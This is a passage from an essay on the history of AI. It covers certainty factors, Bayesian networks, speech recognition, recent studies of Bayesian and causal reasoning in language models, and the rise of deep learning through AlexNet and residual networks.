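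Certainty factors also double-count evidence. Heckerman imagines radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl disaster has killed thousands. If all three reports come from the same source, they should count for much less than three independent ones, but the formula gives the same result in both cases.

MYCIN's designers avoided ordinary probability because the practical version at the time, nicknamed "idiot Bayes", assumed that a patient had exactly one disease and that the symptoms were independent given that disease. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) showed that the certainty factors they used instead also relied on hidden independence assumptions, which rarely held in practice. In some cases these assumptions were stronger than the ones the designers had wanted to escape. Edward Shortliffe, who helped invent certainty factors,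 later worked with Heckerman on *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which recommended a replacement based on probability.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

The vertical bar means "given". P(*H*), the prior, is the probability of *H* before the evidence arrives, and P(*H* | *E*), the posterior, is its probability afterwards.

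Heckerman supposes that the chance of a burglary is 1 in 10,000, that a burglary sets off the alarm 95% of the time, and that with no burglary or earthquake the alarm still sounds 1% of the time. If earthquakes are ignored, a million occasions would include 100 burglaries, which set off 95 alarms, and 999,900 occasions without a burglary, which produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms come from burglaries, so the posterior probability of a burglary, given an alarm, is 0.94%.

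The alarm is 95 times as likely with a burglary as without one, so it has made a burglary about 95 times as likely as before. Heckerman's formula converts this ratio to a certainty factor of (95 − 1)/95, or about 0.99, the factor Holmes used. His number was a reasonable measure of how much his belief should change, but it leaves out how likely he thought a burglary was before the alarm. A burglary remains very unlikely.

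### Bayesian networks

The size of the tables made probability hard to use in practice. A full joint table lists the probability of every combination of values. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ combinations, so the table needs 1,073,741,823 numbers (the last one can be calculated because the probabilities sum to 1). According to Communications of the ACM, this exponential growth had discouraged AI researchers from using probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl thought that people reasoned with probabilities anyway, so there had to be a practical way for computers to do it.

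His answer was the Bayesian network. In it, each variable has arrows coming from the variables it directly depends on, called its "parents". Each variable needs only a small table, with one probability for each combination of its parents' values. A variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight numbers, so if none of the 30 variables has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough.

Holmes's network has six variables: earthquake (*e*), burglary (*b*), alarm (*a*), newscast (*n*), Watson's call (*w*) and Gibbons's call (*g*). The full table would need 63 numbers. The network needs 12, because it breaks the joint probability into small factors:

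P(*e*, *b*, *a*, *n*, *w*, *g*) = P(*e*) P(*b*) P(*a* | *e*, *b*) P(*n* | *e*) P(*w* | *a*) P(*g* | *a*)

Each missing arrow reduces the number of probabilities that people must specify. Because there is no arrow from burglary to Watson's call, learning of a burglary doesn't change Holmes's estimate of whether Watson will phone once he knows whether the alarm sounded. Heckerman argues that people find such judgements much easier than estimating numbers. People can also give the probability of a symptom given a disease, which doctors prefer, whereas MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease. However, if an arrow is wrongly left out, the network will give wrong answers.

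Like backpropagation, the idea had several inventors. Heckerman credits the geneticist Sewall Wright (1921) and the statistician I. J. Good (1961), among others. Pearl added efficient algorithms and argued for them in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*.

### Passing messages

Pearl's first algorithm, from 1982, works out posteriors by sending small sets of numbers along the arrows. Suppose that both neighbours call, and leave earthquakes aside for now:

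- Watson's call sends the alarm the pair (0.8, 0.4), the probability of his calling if the alarm sounded and if it did not. Gibbons's call sends (0.4, 0.04).
- The alarm multiplies the pairs together, which gives (0.32, 0.016).
- For a burglary, the alarm works out 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.3048. For no burglary, it works out 0.01 × 0.32 + 0.99 × 0.016 = 0.0190. It sends both numbers on.
- The burglary variable multiplies these by its priors, 0.0001 and 0.9999, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of a burglary is 0.16%.

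With earthquakes included, the network also handles the radio newscast correctly, whether or not someone has called, without a separate rule for each case. If someone has called, then on Heckerman's numbers the news raises the probability that the alarm sounded from 17% to 73% but lowers the probability of a burglary from 0.16% to 0.06%. If nobody has called, the news leaves the probability of a burglary at 0.01%.

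In a network without loops, one message in each direction along each arrow is enough. Backpropagation similarly saves work by computing shared intermediate results once. In a network with loops, evidence can return to where it started and be counted twice, as with the Chernobyl reports.

Exact methods for networks with loops exist, but they can take exponentially long. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A fast method that worked on every network would therefore also give fast methods for many other problems, such as scheduling and logic puzzles, and most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. Many real networks are still easy, and for others researchers use approximations, such as simulating the network thousands of times and counting the results. But a general intelligence could not do exact Bayesian reasoning about everything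 it knew, so if AGI needs Bayesian reasoning, that reasoning would have to be approximate.

### Speech recognition and the turn to statistics

Engineers at IBM had been using probability since the 1970s to turn speech into text, in research that the company did not regard as AI. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes a chain of hidden states, each depending only on the one before and each producing something observable. In speech recognition, roughly, the hidden states are the words and the observations are the sounds. Because a chain has no loops, inference is exact and fast.

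Bayes' rule splits the problem in two:

P(words | sounds) ∝ P(sounds | words) × P(words)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor describes how people pronounce words, and the second describes which word sequences are likely in the first place. A model of the second factor is called a language model, and IBM learned the model's probabilities by counting words in text.

Many researchers thought a program could not transcribe speech using data alone, because understanding a sentence seemed to require knowledge of the world. A standard example was "Time flies like an arrow. Fruit flies like a banana." A program has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. The IBM group, under Fred Jelinek, relied on data anyway. Its best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had digitized while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could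 reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night for each sentence.

By about 1992, statistical parsing had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language processing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in 1995, emphasized probabilistic methods and became the standard AI textbook. Russell credits Pearl's networks with winning over leading researchers from both the logic and the neural-network camps within a few years.

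Pearl and IBM used probability for different purposes. In Pearl's networks, the variables and arrows meant something to the experts who drew them, so a program could explain its conclusions. IBM's models contained huge numbers of learned probabilities that nobody could read as reasons. Pearl has dismissed current machine learning, which resembles IBM's approach, as "just fitting a curve to data". People who say that AGI depended on probabilistic reasoning may mean either tradition.

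### The weak claim: a probabilistic objective

On the weaker view, AGI needed training that treats prediction as a matter of probability. Today's language models certainly got this kind of training. The probability of a text breaks down exactly into a series of next-word predictions (strictly, models predict tokens, which are often pieces of words):

P(*w₁*, *w₂*, …, *wₙ*) = P(*w₁*) × P(*w₂* | *w₁*) × … × P(*wₙ* | *w₁*, …, *wₙ₋₁*)

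This holds for any text, with no assumptions about independence. A model that predicts every next word therefore defines a joint distribution over whole texts. In Pearl's terms, it is a Bayesian network in which every earlier word is a parent of the next one. Storing the probabilities in a table would be impractical, since even ten words of context from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 10^47 rows. Language models keep all the arrows within their context and replace the table with a neural network, whereas Pearl removed arrows to keep tables small.

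Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which adds up −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of the sequence is their product, 0.01, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30 = 4.61, which is −log 0.01. If training raises the last probability to 0.2, the product doubles and the loss falls to 3.91. Lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the training text, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

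This loss also rewards accurate uncertainty. If a sentence continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, the average loss is lowest when the model gives them those probabilities. Other losses, such as the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, have the same property, so cross-entropy could probably be replaced. It is harder to imagine training on raw text without some loss of this kind, because most sentences could continue in many ways.

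Under the weak claim, though, Bayesian networks don't deserve much credit, because the statistician Ronald Fisher set out maximum likelihood in 1922 and IBM was fitting language models before Pearl's first paper on Bayesian networks. Later stages of training are also different, since they often reward whole answers instead of training the model to reproduce a text.

### Boltzmann machines

Hinton and Sejnowski's Boltzmann machine, with its randomly switching units, belongs to both the neural and the probabilistic tradition. Its weights determine how often each overall pattern of on and off units occurs. Leaving out the terms for single units, the energy of a pattern *s* is

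*E*(*s*) = −Σ *wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ*

where *sᵢ* is 1 if unit *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and the sum counts each pair of units once. The probability of a pattern is proportional to e^(−*E*). With two units and a weight of 1 between them, "both on" is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as each of the other three patterns, so it occurs 2.72/5.72 = 48% of the time.

If both units are on in 80% of the training examples, the weight should rise. The learning rule is:

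Δ*wᵢⱼ* = ε × (how often *i* and *j* are on together in the data − how often they are on together when the machine runs freely)

In this case the weight settles at about 2.48, where the two frequencies match. The rule follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, so it has the same objective as cross-entropy training but doesn't use backpropagation. However, the machine has to run for a long time to estimate the second frequency, and the estimate is noisy, which is one reason backpropagation did better on NETtalk. A simplified version of the machine later became the building block of deep belief networks, which helped to revive deep learning in 2006.

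### The strong claim: Pearl and Tenenbaum

A much stronger claim is that AGI needs explicit models of how the world works, and that fitting predictions to data is not enough. Pearl's version concerns cause and effect. He distinguishes three levels of question, which he calls the ladder of causation. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives their standard notation, and Holmes's alarm can illustrate them:

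- **Association, P(*y* | *x*).** Holmes hears the alarm. How likely is a burglary? The answer is 0.94%.
- **Intervention, P(*y* | do(*x*)).** Holmes makes the alarm sound by pressing the test button. How likely is a burglary now? It is still 0.01%, because pressing the button does not attract burglars.
- **Counterfactual, P(*yₓ* | *x′*, *y′*).** There was a burglary and the alarm sounded. Would it have sounded without the burglary? The answer depends on what else was happening, such as an earthquake.

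The argument for Pearl's ladder of causation is mathematical. A network with an arrow from burglary to alarm and one with the arrow reversed can both fit the observed frequencies perfectly. Their predictions differ only for what happens when someone presses the alarm button. More observations of these two variables cannot show which network is right, so a learner needs experiments or causal assumptions. In his *Turing Award Lecture*, Pearl proposed testing machines with a "mini-Turing Test" of causal questions.

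Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, studies how people learn from very little data. In one of his experiments, people saw the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 and had to guess which others belonged to the same set. Most chose powers of two, although "even numbers" also fits. Bayes' rule explains why they preferred the smaller set. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 upwards, so four random draws from the powers of two are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as likely to give those numbers as four random draws from the even numbers.

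Tenenbaum argues more broadly that people learn quickly because they already have structured models of objects, forces and other minds, which they combine and revise by roughly Bayesian reasoning. On this view, intelligence consists largely of building models that explain the world, and recognising patterns is only part of it. In 2015 he, Brenden Lake and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a model that represented each handwritten character as a small program for drawing it. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the model had to find the same character among 20. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a convolutional network. At the time, this was good evidence that explicit models had an advantage over neural networks.

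### Whether trained networks learn Bayes' rule

Ordinary training can produce Bayesian behaviour without anyone building it in. Suppose that half the sequences in a training set come from a fair coin and half from a coin with two heads. A network is given one head and must predict the next flip. By Bayes' rule, the coin now has a 2/3 chance of being two-headed, so the probability of another head is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. In the training data, 5/6 of the sequences that start with a head continue with another, so a network that matches the data makes the same prediction as Bayes' rule.

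In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove that, in general, the predictor with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is the Bayesian one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real network will learn this predictor, so they trained small networks on puzzles with known exact answers.

In one puzzle, a secret code matched 20 symbols to 20 others, one to one. The network was given some of the pairs and had to predict the next. About 2.4 billion billion codes are possible, far too many to memorise. The researchers compared the network's uncertainty with the correct amount, measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip). A transformer with 2.7 million weights was off by 0.003 bits on average. In another puzzle, the transformer had to track a hidden Markov model, with new probabilities each time, and was off by less than 0.0001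 bits. On sequences two and a half times as long as those in training, the error grew to 0.03 bits.

The network's design mattered a great deal. A plain multi-layer network of similar size was off by 1.85 bits on the codes. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step, handled the codes well but was off by 0.41 bits on the hidden Markov models. All the networks had the same objective, so a probabilistic loss was not enough by itself. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes similar successes by Reuter and colleagues, whose specially trained transformers often matched or came close to standard Bayesian methods on more realistic statistical problems.

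Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, found clear failures on a harder task, similar to Tenenbaum's number game, in which the network had to work out which *kind* of rule was producing the data. In one version, the rule either shifted all 16 numbers by the same amount, wrapping round at the end, or matched them up at random. After three pairs that fit a shift, the correct probability of a shift is 99.5%. A small transformer learned this well, with an average error of 0.12 bits, and larger ones reduced the error to 0.005 bits.

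When the researchers relabelled the numbers with arbitrary symbols in every sequence, and supplied the key, the error jumped to 1.28 bits. A network with 112 times as many weights still had an error of 1.17 bits. Training also failed on rules of the form *y* = *ax* + *b*, again with wrap-around, and a ninefold increase in network size made no difference. These results are evidence against the idea that a large enough transformer will learn any Bayesian calculation. The calculation may still be learnable, though. The network also made no progress on the shift task for 80,000 training steps before suddenly learning it, and the researchers did not try all the same training methods on the *y* = *ax* + *b* rules.

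General-purpose language models are a more direct test, since nobody trained them for these puzzles. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether models give consistent probabilities for related events. When they asked about the events in separate conversations, most models were inconsistent in more than half of the cases. When they asked in one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of cases and the smaller Gemma 4 in one of 30.

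They then invented a set of fictional proteins. Each model received the prior probabilities and the exact rules for how each protein behaves, chose experiments, and updated its probabilities after each result. Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. Models that could reason step by step first came very close to the program's answers, and Gemma 4 matched them throughout. On a harder version with no simple formula for the answer, Gemini correctly identified simulation as the method to use, but without a way to run one it made up the results. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and matched the exact program.

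Some results are weaker. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models revised their beliefs about a court case in a roughly Bayesian way, but made predictable errors even when told to follow Bayes' rule. Court evidence comes without exact probabilities, so this task is closer to most real decisions than the protein task is.

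The protein experiment partly supports both sides. Gemini had no built-in Bayesian network, which counts against the view that engineers must put one in. But it solved the hard version by writing and running an explicit probabilistic model, which is close to what Tenenbaum says intelligence involves. The strong claim looks much more plausible if "explicit models" includes those a system builds itself as needed. There are now some theorems on the separate question of whether a capable agent must also have a model of the world in its weights.

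### Whether they can handle causes

Language models' scores on causal questions have risen quickly but are hard to interpret. The best-known test, CLadder, generates yes-or-no questions from all three levels of Pearl's ladder. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports scores of 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.0% for OpenAI's o1 on a sample of 100 CLadder questions.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that such scores measure causal reasoning. For many CLadder questions, comparing the first two probabilities in the text gives the right answer. A random forest, a simple statistical method that does not represent causation, reached 87% using superficial features of the questions. When the researchers deleted the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 points. The models might have filled that gap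 from general knowledge, but they could not have recovered missing probabilities that way, and they still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the probabilities were removed.

On CounterBench, a different set of counterfactual questions, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. But the test has problems too, since the random forest scored 79.1% on it. Familiar words also seem to help models. In *Caliper* (2026), replacing variable names with anonymous ones cut the accuracy of five small open models on intervention questions from 61.8% to 54.2%.

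Pearl's argument is about learning from passive observation, but current AI agents can also run experiments. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. An agent had about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so that knowledge of real greenhouses would not reveal the answer, then simulated the recommended fix to see if it worked.

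OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both fixed the system and explained the fault correctly in 43% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 32%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, and several other models in almost none. When there were two independent causes, no model found a working fix in more than 6% of cases. The same researchers also set more specific tasks, such as finding all the causes of a given variable or choosing a treatment that does no harm, on which the best agent scored 94%. Agents are evidently much better at answering a causal question they are given than at working out what to investigate.

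Part of the difficulty was keeping track of results. In the standard test, agents saw only their own notes and the latest result. Giving GPT-6 Astra the full history, without adding any new way of representing causes, raised its success rate from 41% to 56%.

Chen and colleagues also tried two conventional programs. One inferred a causal diagram from the data, then tested the likely causes, and found a working fix about 46% of the time. A cruder program, which tested the controls most correlated with output, found one about 51% of the time, compared with about 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither program could handle two independent causes. An explicit causal diagram therefore gave no advantage on the problems the language models could not solve, although a more sophisticated causal method might do better.

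## Deep learning, 2006 to 2016

By 2000, neural networks were out of favour again, and reviewers turned down many papers on them. Many researchers preferred to sort images or documents into categories with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two categories by the widest margin. Training always finds the best such boundary, so users did not have to worry about local minima. Support vector machines also did about as well as ordinary neural networks on handwritten digits.

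Networks had not become much deeper either. Sejnowski (2020) recalls in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* that networks in the 1980s rarely had more than one hidden layer. Glorot and Bengio (2010) wrote in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that nobody appeared to have trained deep networks successfully before 2006. Their claim overlooks LeNet and the networks Ivakhnenko trained in the 1960s, but it is about right for general-purpose networks trained with backpropagation.

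### Vanishing gradients

Most networks still used the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Its slope, σ(*z*) × (1 − σ(*z*)), peaks at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when *z* = 0. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope at every layer, so ten layers can shrink it to 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its size. The weights in the early layers then barely change from their random starting values, and the later layers receive scrambled input.

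Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed this problem in his 1991 thesis. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) summarises his argument, which concerned recurrent networks, where each time step acts as another layer. At each step, the backward pass multiplies the error signal by a weight and a slope. The signal vanishes if the product of the two is always below 1, and grows exponentially if it is always above 1, in which case the weights may oscillate. With sigmoid units, the product stays below 1 whenever the weight is smaller than 4.

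Larger weights don't cure the problem, because they push the sigmoid towards its flat ends. Suppose a unit's only input is 0.5. A weight of 1 gives a sum of 0.5 and a slope of 0.235, so the product of weight and slope is 0.235. A weight of 3 raises the product to 0.45, but a weight of 8 lowers it to 0.14, because the slope has fallen to 0.018. The best weight is close to 3, and ten layers at 0.45 still shrink the gradient to about 1/3,000 of its size. A larger step size doesn't help either, because it enlarges the changes in every layer by the same factor and leaves the early layers just as far behind.

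Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was the LSTM, in which each memory cell feeds its value back to itself with a weight and a slope of exactly 1, so an error signal can pass back through any number of time steps without shrinking. Other units, called gates, control what enters and leaves each cell. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the LSTM could link events more than 1,000 steps apart. The LSTM dealt with the problem across time steps, but networks with many different layers between input and output still had it.

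### Pre-training, one layer at a time

The first remedy to attract wide attention came from the probabilistic tradition. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) set out to train large Bayesian networks with many hidden layers. This was difficult because of the effect in the example of Holmes's burglar alarm, where news of an earthquake makes a burglary a less likely cause of the alarm. In a densely connected network, thousands of possible hidden causes of each image affect one another's probabilities in this way, and computing their joint probabilities is impractical.

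Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has connections only between a visible layer (the pixels) and a hidden layer. Given an image, each hidden unit's probability of being on depends only on the pixels, so the program can set all the hidden units at once. The program also uses a shortcut to avoid running the machine for a long time without an input image. It sets the hidden units from a real image, reconstructs the image from them, sets the hidden units again from the reconstruction, and adjusts the weights to make the real image more likely than the reconstruction.

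To build a deep network, Hinton and his co-authors stacked these machines:

1. Train one machine on the images.
2. Freeze its weights, run every image through it, and treat the hidden units' outputs as a new set of data.
3. Train another machine on that data, and repeat for as many layers as desired.
4. Fine-tune all the weights together.

No error signal has to cross more than one layer until the last step, fine-tuning. By then the weights already detect useful features, so they need only small corrections. Later versions used backpropagation for fine-tuning.

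The network, which had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, misread 1.25% of 10,000 test digits. Hinton and colleagues compared this with 1.4% for support vector machines and 1.5% for the best backpropagation networks not specially designed for the task. The 15-digit lead over support vector machines could have been due to chance, and convolutional networks already did better than all three. Another experiment that year was more convincing. A very deep network had to compress images into six numbers and then reconstruct them. Without pre-training, it always produced the average of the training images, but with pre-training its reconstructions were almost perfect.

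Researchers took this as the breakthrough that made deep networks practical. In his conference tutorial *Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton (2007) promised to show how models of unlabelled data could make classification "work much better". Unlabelled data were plentiful, whereas people had to label data by hand.

### Better starting weights, ReLUs and dropout

Glorot and Bengio found that training from random weights did so badly partly because the weights were the wrong size. If a unit adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with variance *v*, the variance of the sum is about *nv* times that of the inputs. The usual method of choosing weights made *nv* equal to 1/3, so over ten layers the variance of the signal falls by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, before counting any further shrinkage from the activation functions. Setting *v* to 1/*n* keeps the variance steady in the forward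 pass. The backward pass needs *v* to be 1 divided by the number of outputs, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise between the two values.

The ReLU's slope is exactly 1 for positive sums, so the slopes along any route through active units multiply to 1 and don't shrink the gradient, however many layers there are. The weights still affect the gradient, so ReLU networks also need well-chosen starting values. For negative sums the slope is 0, which blocks the gradient and appeared to be a drawback. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) tested whether it was by comparing the ReLU with a smoothed version that never blocks the gradient completely. The smoothed version usually did worse. The paper suggested that blocked routes do little harm as long as some units in each layer stay active.

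They also trained each kind of network with and without pre-training. The table gives the percentage of test images each network got wrong. "Tanh", the usual choice at the time, is an S-shaped curve centred on zero.

| Images | Training examples | ReLU, pre-trained | ReLU, from random weights | Tanh, pre-trained | Tanh, from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.57 |
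| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 49.96 | 50.86 | 50.79 | 52.62 |
| Toys (NORB) | 233,172 | 16.46 | 16.40 | 17.66 | 19.29 |
| Distorted characters (NISTP) | 82 million | 32.86 | 32.64 | 35.89 | 36.46 |

On the two larger datasets, ReLU networks did as well without pre-training as with it. On the distorted characters, switching from tanh to ReLU lowered the error by three or four percentage points, far more than pre-training did for either kind of network. These networks had only two or three hidden layers, so the results are weak evidence about much deeper ones.

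Dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012, addressed overfitting. For each training example, the program switches off each hidden unit with a probability of one half. Because any of the other units may be off, each unit has to learn a feature that is useful alongside many combinations of them. After training, all the units stay on and the program halves their outputs to compensate.

### Graphics chips, ImageNet and AlexNet

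Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games, do many such multiplications at once. In 2009 two of Hinton's students used GPUs to build a pre-trained deep network that slightly beat the best existing system at recognising speech sounds. According to *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, this revived several leading speech groups' interest in neural networks. By 2012 Google was using a deep network for voice search on Android phones.

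Large labelled datasets were the other missing resource. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators built ImageNet by collecting photographs from the internet and paying people online to label them. Its annual competition supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, many of them hard to tell apart, such as breeds of dog.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students, entered the network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million weights in all. They used ReLUs throughout because a small test network had reached the same training error six times faster with them than with tanh. The full network was too large for one GPU's memory, so they put half of it on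 each of two gaming GPUs and trained it for five to six days.

Overfitting was a serious danger. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply at most 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per weight. To reduce overfitting, Krizhevsky and Sutskever used dropout in two of the fully connected layers and trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which gave them more varied examples from the same labels.

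The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's top five guesses. AlexNet's error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on features that people had designed. The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. A single network was wrong about 18% of the time, which would still have won easily. Depth mattered too, since removing any one of the middle layers raised the error by about two percentage points when only the first guess counted.

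Computer vision researchers changed course within about two years. Bengio and colleagues write that the field rapidly abandoned hand-designed features, a response they call "admirable". By 2014 nearly every ImageNet competitor used a convolutional network, and the winner's error rate had fallen to about 7%. By then Google had bought the company that AlexNet's three creators set up, and other large firms were hiring their own deep learning researchers.

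### Residual connections

Researchers then added more layers, but beyond a certain depth the results got worse. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an ordinary network of 56 layers had a higher error than one of 20 layers, even on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, the deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 20 layers and passing their output unchanged through the other 36, but training did not produce that solution.

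He's group added residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add it to the output. If *F* is what the layer computes, the result is

*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*)

*F* can be zero in a layer that has nothing useful to add. Residual connections also help keep the gradient from shrinking, because the slope of *y* is 1 plus the slope of *F*. If *F* has a slope of 0.1, ten ordinary layers multiply the gradient by a ten-billionth, but ten layers with residual connections multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The LSTM also preserves the gradient through a route with a slope of 1. Schmidhuber's group had published a similar design, with gates, earlier the same year.

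With residual connections, He's group trained a network of 152 layers and won the 2015 competition with an error of 3.6%. They doubted that vanishing gradients had made deep networks without these connections hard to train, because their ordinary networks already rescaled the signals in each layer (batch normalisation) and had gradients of a reasonable size. Residual connections clearly worked, but preventing vanishing gradients may not be the whole reason.

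### How pre-training got too much credit

In 2010 Schmidhuber's group trained networks with two to nine hidden layers on handwritten digits without pre-training. Many people had concluded from the experiments of 2006 that deep networks needed pre-training, though those experiments had shown only that it was enough to make some of them trainable. The group used plain backpropagation on a GPU, with tanh units rather than ReLUs, and continually generated new distorted copies of the training digits. Their best network, which had five hidden layers, misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 125 for Hinton's deep belief network.

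Hinton's group was slow to give up pre-training. Krizhevsky and colleagues left unsupervised pre-training out of AlexNet to keep their experiments simple, but wrote that they still expected it to help. Within a few years, hardly anyone used stacked Boltzmann machines. Better starting weights and ReLUs kept gradients from vanishing, and large labelled datasets provided the information that pre-training had drawn from unlabelled images. In Mackie's terms, pre-training was a necessary part of one combination that worked, but researchers wrongly thought that every working combination needed it.

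Bengio and colleagues credit unsupervised pretraining with overcoming the accepted wisdom that deep networks were hard to train, and the 2009 speech system depended on it. In his 2024 Nobel lecture, Hinton compared Boltzmann machines to an enzyme, which speeds up a reaction but is not part of the product. That seems fair, although the 2010 digit-recognition results suggest that faster hardware would soon have made deep networks practical to train anyway.

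Pre-training later returned for a different purpose. A language model first learns to predict words in a huge body of unlabelled text, then trains further on more specific tasks. The "P" in GPT stands for "pre-trained". This method keeps the earlier principle of learning from raw data first, but all the layers now learn together, by backpropagation. It is used because text is abundant and labels are scarce, and no longer to get around vanishing gradients. Glorot and colleagues had noted in 2011 that ReLU networks could still gain from pre-training if there was plenty of unlabelled data.

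### One advance or several

The idea that a network should learn its features in many layers, each building on the one before, is much older than 2006. Bengio and colleagues describe AlexNet, despite its novelties, as basically the kind of convolutional network that LeCun's group had been developing for years. If deep learning is the advance that changed AI in the 2010s, the term must therefore refer to several developments together, not just to the idea of learning features in layers.

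Starting weights, ReLUs, dropout and residual connections were ideas that each take only a few lines of code, whereas GPUs and labelled images were resources. Sejnowski notes that the IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could do 12,000 multiplications a second, while a phone from 2015 could do 34 billion operations a second. Software is harder to classify. Free packages such as Theano and Torch computed the backward pass automatically, so researchers could try a new design without deriving its gradient by hand. ImageNet was also partly an idea, because someone had to decide that a million labelled photographs were worth collecting when most researchers were working on better algorithms.

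The sixfold speed-up from ReLUs in Krizhevsky's small test equals about four and a half years of hardware progress, if computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year. On that evidence, ReLUs were an accelerating advance, like most of the refinements that have since cut the computation needed to match AlexNet. Residual connections seem to have contributed differently. Adding layers to an ordinary network made it worse, so spending more on the same design would not have helped, though some other fix might have.

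Computing power and data would not have been enough on their own either, because training also required suitable algorithms. But most of the methods AlexNet used had existed since 1989, and the amount of computing and data had changed the most by 2012. Listing "deep learning" beside backpropagation as a discovery is misleading, because deep learning is a combination of parts, several of which had to be in place at once. One of those parts is backpropagation, a single algorithm that many people found independently.

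### The case that deep learning is a foundation for AGI

Sejnowski calls deep learning "foundational for building artificial general intelligence". His most persuasive reason is about scale. Many earlier AI programs needed vastly more computation as problems grew, because the number of combinations to consider multiplied. The computation needed to train a network grows only in proportion to its number of weights, and performance kept improving as networks got larger. Sejnowski sees a parallel in evolution, since the human cortex has a similar structure throughout and expanded enormously relative to the rest of the brain. He regards human reasoning as proof that large systems of networks can plan and make decisions.

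Bengio and colleagues stress how networks represent things. In a logic-based program, "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are separate symbols, related only in the ways that people have specified. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the two lists are similar because people use the words in similar ways. Whatever the network learns about Tuesday largely carries over to Thursday. Every general intelligence needs some way to apply old knowledge to new cases, and deep networks get one from ordinary training.

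These are good reasons to think that deep learning belongs to some set of advances sufficient for AGI. They don't show that it belongs to every such set, and all four men had spent decades on neural networks. None of them claimed that deep learning was enough. Sejnowski thought "major breakthroughs" would have to come first. He pointed to brain regions outside the cortex that handle rewards and movement, to how the brain routes information between specialised areas, and to memory that can take in new experience without damaging old knowledge.

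In 2021 Bengio and colleagues wrote that deep learning had deficiencies that scaling alone could not overcome. They wanted systems that learn from far fewer examples, cope when conditions differ from those in training, and carry out deliberate sequences of reasoning, which they described as "still in its infancy". Deliberate reasoning has since advanced the most, and models now prove open conjectures. This took further training on step-by-step reasoning as well as larger networks. Lasting memory is still weak.

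### Hinton's doubts and the "one-trick pony"

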